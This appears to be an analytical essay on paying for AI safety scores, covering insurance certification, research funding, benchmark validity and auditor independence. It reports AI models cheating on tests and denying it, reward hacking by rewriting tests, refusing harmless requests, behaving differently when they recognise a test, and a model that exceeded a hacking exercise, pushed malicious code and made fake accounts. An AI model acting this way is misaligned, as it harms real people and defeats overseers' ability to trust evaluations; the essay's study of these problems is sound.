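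The standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Some are safeguards, such as a filter against invented answers or a plan for handling incidents. Others are tests, in which AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of simulated situations based on real failures and published research. In one such failure, an Air Canada chatbot made up a refund policy. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that bought the first insurance policy backed by the standard, reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories.

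Two of AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, explained the business in The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast whose host had invested in the company. Developers pay a five- or six-figure sum for a one-year certificate and must take new tests every quarter. In the first round, an agent may fail up to 25% of certain attacks. After the developer adds safeguards, the founders often see failure rates drop by 90%, which would cut 25% to 2.5%.

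Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but AI agents are too new to have many. Dattani proposes treating failed tests as if they were accidents. Suppose a customer-service agent leaks private data in 1 of every 100 test attacks, criminals attack it 20 times a year, and each leak costs $200,000. The expected loss is 20 × 0.01 × $200,000, or $40,000 a year. Safeguards that cut the failure rate by 90% would reduce the expected loss to $4,000, and the insurer could pass on part of the saving. But the test measures only the failure rate. The insurer has to estimate the number of attacks and assume that criminals will attack much as the testers did.

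The certificate may be worth more to a developer than a discount on its insurance. Nat Friedman, who led the first investment in AIUC, used to run the software company GitHub, where customers were wary of adopting its AI coding assistant (Fortune, 2025). Dattani says large companies now ask the makers of agents for their AIUC-1 report before buying. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lovable, which makes a coding agent, was aiming at corporate buyers when it gained the certificate in 2026. A developer that could lose a large contract has a stronger reason to pass than one that saves a little on its premium, so buyers may matter more than insurers as payers for scores.

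### Whose harms the standard covers

Kvist and Dattani's team asked more than 500 people at companies that use AI what worried them. The answers included data leaks, bad medical advice to customers and discrimination against job applicants. Most of these concerns were uncontroversial. The disagreements were about harms to society, such as a coding tool helping someone mount much larger cyberattacks. Kvist said that checking for this might seem "a little bit overkill" to any single buyer, but AIUC included such harms, reasoning that one bad incident could set back the whole industry.

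The checks on those harms may be weaker. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, warns that documents alone can satisfy requirements in the safety and society sections. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), published by Mindgard, a company that sells AI testing, says adversarial tests are compulsory for the security, safety and reliability sections. The two accounts disagree about safety, but neither describes such tests as compulsory for the society section, which covers harm to people who are not customers. Here the funding claim looks right, because the money goes to failures that tests can detect and that cause financial losses for someone who can claim on an insurance policy.

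Very large harms are also hard to insure. The founders hope to begin with risks that cost millions of dollars and work up to tens of billions as insurers gain confidence. Kvist doubts that private insurers could cover the largest risks, and points to American nuclear plants, whose operators must buy insurance while the government backstops damage above roughly $15 billion. A policy limit like this keeps the insurer solvent, but damage above the limit does not affect the premium. So a developer that made a catastrophe less likely would get a discount only for the part of the loss the insurer might have had to pay.

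### The certifier sells the insurance

AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also accredits the auditors, who collect evidence and write reports. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated and inflated the ratings. The developer chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so a developer could have a simple version of its product certified and let buyers assume the certificate covers the whole range.

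The founders reply that insurance gives them a financial stake in being right, which the rating agencies lacked. AIUC is a managing general agent, meaning that it designs and prices policies for insurers, who pay the claims. Those insurers pay AIUC less when losses are high, and Kvist says they would stop working with it after very large losses. The history of insurance also supports the founders' argument. Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, set up in Philadelphia in 1752, drew up building rules and sent out inspectors, and insurers later funded the laboratory whose safety mark appears on electrical goods.

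So it isn't unusual, or necessarily bad, for an insurer to inspect what it insures. But Franklin's company had to pay when a house burned down, whereas AIUC's partners, such as the insurer Beazley, would pay for a disaster, and AIUC would lose commission and perhaps its business. That gives AIUC an incentive, but a weaker one than bearing the loss would, and only if there is a policy. If a certified developer buys no cover through AIUC, or its agent harms someone who never makes a claim, AIUC keeps the certification fee and loses only some reputation.

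### Do the scores predict losses?

Even an insurer with the right incentives needs a test that predicts claims. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, the consultant Joerg Proeve writes that underwriters would have to know how a test result relates to the frequency of losses, what those losses are likely to cost, and how they would add up across many policies. Proeve has seen no public demonstration of these links. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose." According to Global Reinsurance, the broker's reason is that benchmarks score a model's ability on fixed tasks, while insurers need to know how the model fails. Gallagher Re's report, by Pocock, in *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, drew attention because reinsurers, who insure the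 insurers, would carry much of the risk.

The lack of evidence does not show that the scores are useless, because AI liability claims are still rare and it takes many policies to detect a difference between rare events. Suppose certification halves the share of agents that lead to a claim each year, from 2% to 1%. A researcher would need to follow about 2,300 policies for certified agents and 2,300 for uncertified ones for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Proeve describes a market with only a few early sellers and calls their total premium for dedicated AI cover "immaterial".

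| Seller | What the cover or its price depends on |
|---|---|
| AIUC | Audit against its own standard |
| Armilla AI | Its experience of evaluating more than 500 AI systems |
| Munich Re | A promised level of performance: the policy pays if accuracy falls below it |
| Testudo | Records of lawsuits over AI |
| Vouch, Hartford and Hiscox | Revenue, headcount, industry and past claims |

The sellers in the last row offer ordinary technology insurance with AI added, and they don't evaluate the model. Revenue and headcount are easier to count than failed tests, but they are weak evidence of safety. Other insurers ask about a company's procedures, such as whether a person approves the agent's decisions. This is practice-based payment, and it has the usual weakness. Proeve recalls that applicants for cyber insurance used to tick a box saying they had multi-factor login, and that half the time they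 had not set it up properly. Insurers didn't check until the ransomware attacks of 2020 and 2021 forced them to.

If more insurers did reward benchmark scores, they could increase their own risk of receiving many claims at once. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* reports Pocock's concern that developers chasing a narrow set of benchmarks will make their models more alike. Suppose an insurer covers 100 agents, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the agents fail independently, the insurer can expect about one claim a year. If they all share the same flaw, it may go decades without a claim and then receive 100 at once. The average is the same, but 100 simultaneous claims could bankrupt the insurer, and the agents' individual scores would not have shown that risk.

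### Two-thirds of one funder's grants

The best-known figure on research money comes from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, based on Open Philanthropy's grant database. Evaluations and benchmarks received 68% of the $28 million in technical safety grants in 2024, or about $19 million. The rest went to areas such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), robustness and training new researchers. The analysis took a few hours and classified most grants by name alone, so the percentage is approximate.

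It also found that Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants for work other than evaluation had fallen by more than 80%, from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024. Evaluation crowding out other research would explain less than half of this $51 million fall in annual funding, even if every dollar spent on evaluation in 2024 would otherwise have gone to that research, so something else must have reduced the total.

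Most of the evaluation grants also came from a single call for proposals. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic tasks, and it made the grants the next year. A funder that runs one large call at a time will seem to favor a different subject each year, so a single year's figures are weak evidence of a lasting preference.

The more serious criticism in the analysis is that tests may show when dangerous systems appear without stopping anyone from building them. According to the analysis, very few of the grants went directly to making systems safe. Donors to REDD+ similarly spent far more on preparing countries to measure forest carbon than on actual reductions in emissions.

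### What the funders did next

In 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research. This call was much broader than the benchmark call, but the list of areas does not show which ones received money.

Governments and companies also funded research that has little to do with benchmarks. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, an international fund that the institute launched in 2025 awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. The Canadian and Australian governments support the fund, along with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a contribution of $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total, and listed computational complexity, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography among the subjects. A proof about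 what a weak overseer can verify may be valuable, but it doesn't raise any model's safety score. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, the round was worth about $36 million, nearly twice what Open Philanthropy had spent on evaluation in 2024. The institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, so this change may not last either.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to research further removed from testing. Manifund, a charity that lets individual experts give away donors' money, reports that Coefficient Giving awarded $160 million to Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training, after Timaeus merged with another group called Resolution. Manifund gave Timaeus its first $143,000 and so has a reason to publicise the grant, but the size of the grant is a matter of fact. It is more than eight times the 2024 funding for evaluations, so any breakdown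 by topic that includes it will look very different from the one for 2024.

Manifund's own early record is more mixed. Manifund lists six successes from 2023 and 2024, which received about $740,000 in total. Of that, $525,000 went to two projects: a 3,600-question benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and Apollo Research, which builds tests for scheming by AI models. The rest went to Timaeus, interpretability tools, research on AI consciousness and a publication about China. Manifund chose these successes in hindsight, so they do not show how it divided its whole budget, but they do show that funders who liked tests also backed work that nobody could score.

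Ordinary grants make it fairly easy to fund work that is hard to measure. A funder pays before the work begins, based on its opinion of the people and the idea. Unlike an insurer deciding on a discount, it does not need a unit of output to write into a contract.

### Useful, urgent or easy?

In a later *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations, which closed in April 2025, Open Philanthropy gave its reasons for funding tests. AI companies had promised to take precautions, such as pausing training, if their models crossed certain capability thresholds. Those promises are of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Open Philanthropy thought that existing tests were not good enough for this, that researchers could not predict capabilities well, and that outside testers had too little access to models.

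Some evidence besides the funder's word supports these reasons. British and American government testers had already used two benchmarks, LAB-Bench and Cybench, to examine new models before release, and the funder counts both among the results of its 2023 call. The work was also urgent, because models outgrow tests quickly. When FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was released, the best models solved less than 2% of it. OpenAI's o3 had reached 25% by the time of the 2025 call, and models reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Governments can rely on such tests only if someone keeps paying for new ones.

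The conditions of the call also suggest that the funder was paying to measure something people measure badly, rather than whatever was easy to measure. The funder asked for tasks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. It preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities, such as the hardest steps in a cyberattack, to tests of general programming skill. It also acknowledged that it is often difficult to assess whether a test measures what it is meant to measure.

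Still, ease of measurement may have influenced the choice of subject. The new benchmarks had to test what agents can do, and it is easier to find out whether a model can break into a computer than whether it would. The call did include scheming and other abilities that could undermine human oversight, but there too the funder wanted tests of ability. A funder can have good reasons for supporting capability tests and also be more comfortable funding them than alignment research, where nobody agrees on what would count as success. Grant records aren't enough to separate these motives, particularly without a list of the proposals the funder turned down.

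### Prizes and promises to buy

The choice would be starker if donors paid for results. Several people proposed this in 2026, when AI fortunes seemed likely to bring in more money than existing grant-makers could easily handle. Donors could offer a prize to whoever first solves a stated problem, or make an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet if it meets a specification. Donors used such a commitment to encourage vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries.

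In *AI safety prizes* (July 2026), Delaney considered which parts of AI safety would suit such payments. Prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner and judges can easily recognise a solution. Delaney thinks the most suitable field is compute verification, which means checking what a data centre's computers are being used for. Donors could promise to buy a number of devices that let a data centre run existing AI models but not train new ones, and specify the devices' cost and performance in detail.

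Alignment is at the other end. Delaney doubts that anyone could describe a solution, even to a narrow part of the problem, precisely enough for a technical prize. AI control, which tries to keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned, falls in between. Contestants might have to use a weak model to catch a stronger, deliberately misaligned one misbehaving, with a minimum success rate and a limit on computing power. Some interpretability problems also suit prizes. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 to anyone who could find the hidden trigger they had planted in a model. But researchers change methods so quickly that a prize for a particular approach could be out of date within a year.

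If donors replaced grants with technical prizes, money for AI safety would probably go to what is easiest to measure. It would move towards hardware and away from alignment, regardless of which matters more. Delaney warns that people will exploit badly written conditions, and that even a well-written prize could pull researchers away from something more important, which is the multitask problem across a whole field instead of in one teacher's work.

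Donors may find prizes attractive for reasons unrelated to safety. Delaney suggests that some researchers would hesitate to take money from AI company employees, and that clear criteria and independent judges would make them less reluctant. In that case, a measurable goal protects the reputations of both sides. Delaney also argues that donors could invest the prize money until someone wins. A reader of the essay objected that this helps only if donors expect better returns than the contestants do. If everyone can double their money in a year, a prize of £2 million next year is worth no more to a contestant than £1 million today.

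Another reader proposed a prize with no technical specification. For each of ten years, ten successive juries would look back and give $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well in that year. The hundred awards would total $1 billion. A jury that waits ten years can see consequences that no test could have predicted, but researchers would need other income in the meantime, and they would still have to guess what the jurors would admire. Delaney notes the same risk with any panel of experts, since contestants can learn to look good to the judges.

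## Do AI safety scores come apart from safety?

AI safety scores are often poor guides to safety, but there is little evidence that paying for them is the cause. Researchers have traced the gap between scores and safety to weak tests, competition for publicity, the way developers train models and, increasingly, models' ability to recognise when they are being tested.

### Gains that would have come anyway

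A forest project can earn credits for trees that nobody was going to cut down. Similarly, an AI developer can take credit for a safety score that rose only because the model became generally more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how easily this could happen. The title is their word for presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety.

The researchers took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They put the results on a common scale, then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. That combination captured 71% of the variation, so they used it as a single capability score for each model. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking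 by capability and their ranking on the benchmark. A value of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are in reverse order.

| Safety benchmark | What counts as a good result | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
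| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Pairs of general ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68, so ETHICS looks like another test of general ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability.

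The problem of additionality arises here too. Suppose a developer's new model scores 20 points higher on a safety test than its old one, and the trend across other models predicts a gain of 17 from the increase in capability alone. The developer's safety work then accounts for about 3 points. As with forests, this estimate depends heavily on the baseline. If the trend had predicted a gain of 14, the estimate would be 6 points for the same work.

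The other 17 points may still be a gain in safety. A patient who asks about a drug dose is better off with a more accurate model, whatever made it accurate. An insurer that only wants to predict claims can therefore use the whole score, while a funder that wants to know what effect its money had should count only the 3 points.

Where safety scores tend to fall as capability rises, an unchanged score can be the result of successful safety work. If greater capability would have lowered a model's jailbreak score by 5 points and the score stayed the same, the safety work offset a 5-point drop. A payer who rewarded only increases would pay nothing for that work.

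A correlation across models is a rough baseline for any one developer. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety work, so some of the gains that seem to come from capability may have come from that work. Ren and colleagues partly address this by looking at base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant and usually includes safety training. Base models' scores on TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 0.70 with capability.

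Payers can sometimes make a score depend less on capability by changing its formula. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it gets 70% of answers right when it is 70% confident. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which improves when a model is better calibrated or gets more answers right. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure that counted only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.20.

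Newer studies also find that the result depends on the test. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to rankings on other tests of the same thing. By contrast, *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to behave dangerously, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. This fits Ren and colleagues' tentative distinction between tests of what a model knows about ethics, which tend to follow capability, and tests of what it does, which often don't.

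A safety score can correlate with capability even when no one pays for it. Ren and colleagues suspect that companies use such scores to look responsible and that researchers use them to win grants, but they did not test either motive. In one of their cases, Google DeepMind publicized results on part of BBQ, a test of social bias, as a measure of safety. The test's designers had included that part only as a comparison for the questions that do reveal bias.

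### Tests that measure something else

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. About a fifth of the benchmark articles did not define what they were measuring. The reviewers judged 48% of the definitions provided to be contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, so the review is mainly evidence about tests of ability.

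Only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, which matters when payments depend on small differences in score. Suppose two models score 95% and 96% on a 500-question safety test. Two equally safe models would differ by at least one point about 45% of the time, so an insurer that gave a discount for the extra point would often be rewarding chance variation.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. It finds that 81% test only for risks that researchers already know well, 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates, and only 36 benchmarks distinguish between more and less serious harm.

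A pass rate also doesn't reflect how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues give the example of Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 98% of self-harm requests and 85% of requests for sexual content in one benchmark. In a large collection of real conversations, requests for sexual content were more than 100 times as common as self-harm requests. Multiplying each failure rate by how often the request occurs gives one self-harm failure in about 90,000 queries and one sexual-content failure in about 110. (Yu and colleagues print a rate of roughly 1 in 830 for sexual content, which does not follow from their formula.) A buyer would still have to decide how much harm each failure does.

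Some tests measure the wrong thing. One question in BBQ, a bias test, says that a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model may choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to their results on reasoning tests than to their results on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

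Tests with the same label also disagree. Desai and colleagues found many correlations near or below zero among tests of refusal, among tests of bias, and among tests of the ability to detect unsafe content. An insurer that switched from one refusal test to another could therefore reverse its ranking of customers. The tests may disagree partly because words like "bias" cover several different things. But the scoring method also had an effect. In one analysis, two tests were likely to agree if both used an AI model to grade the answers, while sharing a subject made no detectable difference.

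Tests of AI agents have similar faults. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four of them, including R-Judge, which asks a model to say whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, rewards a model for catching unsafe records and penalises false alarms, but gives no direct credit for clearing safe ones. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores

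F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With π at 0.527, as in R-Judge, the score is 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five distinguished safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A developer paid for this score could therefore get a respectable result with a program that never reads the records.

In the same audit, the small Llama-3.1-8B looked safest on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe. AgentHarm measures how much of each harmful task the agent completes, so an agent can also score well because it lacks the skill to complete them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which covers 40 such tests, concludes that we should expect contradictory results from the way the field now builds them.

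All of these faults can arise without payment. Likewise, England's biodiversity units may have been a poor guide to birds and insects before developers had to buy them.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

Developers can also improve a published score by choosing which results to publish. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The press and the industry follow its ranking closely. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers let a few companies privately test many versions of a model, publish the best result and withdraw the others. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its release of Llama 4.

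Suppose all 27 versions were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring version would then score about 20 points above its true level on average. This is the regressional failure that Manheim and Garrabrant described, and it can happen without anyone falsifying anything. In practice the versions probably differ, so the highest-scoring one is likely to be somewhat better as well as lucky.

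Taking part in the Arena also gives companies training data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with publicly available weights shared 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

The incentive here was publicity and the sales that a high rank may bring. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the Arena and had complained that its models were shown to users too rarely. The ranking measures which answers people like, so the study shows how selection works but not that anyone has done it with safety tests.

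A developer seeking cheaper insurance could try to get a better score by submitting several versions of its model, or by running several refusal tests and reporting the most flattering result. The less the tests agree, the more the developer gains from choosing among them, just as forest projects gained from choosing among approved methods that gave very different baselines.

### Training towards the score

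In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when a developer optimises a model heavily for an imperfect score. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a chat model for a smaller model's score. That score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

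One of their methods was to generate many answers and keep the one that the imitation rated highest. The gain in true quality followed the formula

true gain = *d* × (α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's ordinary ones, α is how quickly quality improves at the start, and β is how quickly the imitation's errors erode that gain. The gain is greatest when *d* is α/(2β) and falls to zero when *d* reaches α/β. Optimisation therefore helped when it was moderate and did damage only when it was excessive.

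All the pressure in this experiment came from training, and the researchers could see the turning point, where quality began to fall, because they had the original judge. Developers outside the laboratory have no such judge. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, and that developers therefore need a firm limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. Their warning is reasonable, but an independent measurement of quality could still reveal the fall once it began. They also argue that continued optimisation would end in loss of control, but for that to happen, AI agents would also have to resist correction.

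*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys what models have since learned to do for a higher reward, from padding answers and flattering users to rewriting the tests that check their code. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, all five leading models it tested cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. Cheating on a test of hacking skill makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but the same habit would make it look safer on a test that rewards good behaviour.

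A more ordinary problem with refusal training is that the model may also refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Developers train a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that after such training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts but also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic.

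According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), this happens because models learn to react to wording common in harmful requests, including wording that is harmless in itself. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the stock refusal sentences in the training examples.

Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 requests are harmful and another 200 only look harmful. Training raises refusals of the harmful ones from 5 to 9, and refusals of the others from none to 40. A test made up of harmful prompts would show a real improvement, from 50% to 90%, but would miss the ten mistaken refusals for each extra harmful request stopped. The score still accurately measures refusals of harmful requests, but users get less help with harmless ones, which it leaves out. The multitask model predicts this kind of loss.

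Desai and colleagues found the same trade-off across many models. Models that did better on refusal tests tended to do worse on tests of excessive refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore examines insufficient and excessive refusal together.

But the trade-off may not hold for agents. Wang and colleagues compared how well 18 models avoided harmful tasks with how well they recognised harmless activity, and found almost no correlation (0.02). The correlation across their first seven models was −0.64, which looked like a clear trade-off, but it disappeared when they added more models.

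### When a model recognises the test

In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit cyberattacks were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI says no harm resulted.

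The institute then replayed the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 incident* that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

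AISI (2026) reported in October that newer Claude models attacked less in the replays and more often said that they were being tested. Better training or better recognition of tests could explain the fall in attacks. AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A lower attack rate in tests doesn't by itself show that a model is safer in real use. Suppose an older model attacks in 40% of test runs and a newer one in 10%. Training may have made the newer model less willing to attack anywhere, in which case it would also attack 10% of the time in real use. Or it may recognise the test in three-quarters of runs and never attack in those, but still attack in 40% of the rest, which also gives 10% overall. In real use, this second kind of model would be as dangerous as the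 old one.

Testers could compare the runs in which a model mentions being tested with those in which it doesn't, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The two groups of runs may also differ in other ways. A poorly made simulation might be easy to recognise and also offer the model little to gain from an attack. Training could also have made the model more careful in general, so that it both examines its surroundings more closely and attacks less, without the first causing the second.

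Recognising a test may make a model behave better or worse. People usually worry that a model will behave well because it knows someone is watching, but Mythos 5 used the belief that its targets were simulated as an excuse to attack them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. Good behaviour by a model that recognises the test is harder to interpret.

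Anthropic has tried to measure when models recognise a test without saying so. It uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and counts the test transcripts in which awareness of the test seems to have shaped a real choice. The share of such transcripts was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

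If the remaining 57% of transcripts show how the model behaves in real use, then awareness can lower the measured rate of misbehaviour by at most 43%, and a true rate of 1.75% would be measured as at least 1%. That error would be tolerable for many purposes. But those transcripts may come from easier situations, and the tools may miss some cases where the model recognised a test, so the true error could be much larger.

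Other developers have the same problem. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). Models can recognize a test from inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from software tools. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and when its own staff use them, which provides evidence from outside formal tests.

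Models seem to recognise tests mainly because they are becoming more capable, and nobody has linked this to payment. Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Payment could still make the problem worse, because a developer paid for its score would have less reason to change a model that behaves best when it recognises a test.

### Separating payment from the other pressures

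Researchers have varied the amount of training and the number of versions tested, but none of the experiments above varied what anyone was paid for a score. Money may well cause some of the other pressures, since a company that wants a high public rank presumably also wants customers. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety. They warn that a symptom such as a misleading score does not show which mechanism caused it. They sort the literature into eight subjects, none of which is payment for scores.

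Researchers could isolate the effect of payment by comparing, over time, developers who are offered an insurance discount for a good score with similar developers who are not. They would run both groups' models on the paid test and on an independent test that neither group had trained for. Suppose that the developers offered the discount gained 15 points on the paid test and 10 on the independent one, while the others gained 8 on both. Payment would then have added 7 points to the paid score but only 2 to the independent measure of safety. The paid score would have become a worse guide to safety, even though the discount had made the models safer.

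Schneider could compare the HFC-23 plants with and without payment, but few studies of AI safety scores allow anything similar.

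## Does it matter who pays the verifier?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. When the regulator changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of one group of factories, their auditors filed 80% fewer false readings, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution. This is the strongest evidence on the independence of verifiers. But pollution is much easier to measure than the carbon a forest project saves or the safety of an AI system.

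### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996. Auditors visited each of the more polluting plants in three seasons each year, sampled its air and water, and sent the readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The safeguards were strict on paper, because an audit firm could serve a plant for only three years in a row and the board could disqualify anyone who filed false reports.

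Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. With fees that low, some auditors were probably inventing readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, and changed four things for about half of them. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to a random 20% of the audited sites, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. An auditor who falsified readings at ten plants had an 89%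 chance of being rechecked on at least one of them. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks got 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also rechecked some plants still under the old system. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 7% of these plants over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

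Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the trial had not simply attracted more honest auditors.

Average pollution at the treated plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, gives the reduction as 28%. The improvement was mainly in water pollution, with no clear effect on air. Limiting the influence of a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group lowers the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

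Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the board punished plants, since an honest report changed what a plant did only if the plant expected to be punished. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was slightly over.

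The trial tested the four changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor whose work wasn't rechecked could take the higher fee and still invent readings, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

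Gujarat adopted only some of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the state has assigned auditors at random and fixed their fees since January 2015, but by 2019 it had not introduced the on-site rechecks. Plants now pay the auditors themselves again, but they can't choose a lenient one or bargain over the fee. It is unknown whether this works as well as the full package. India's national rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

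### Can auditors vouch for carbon credits?

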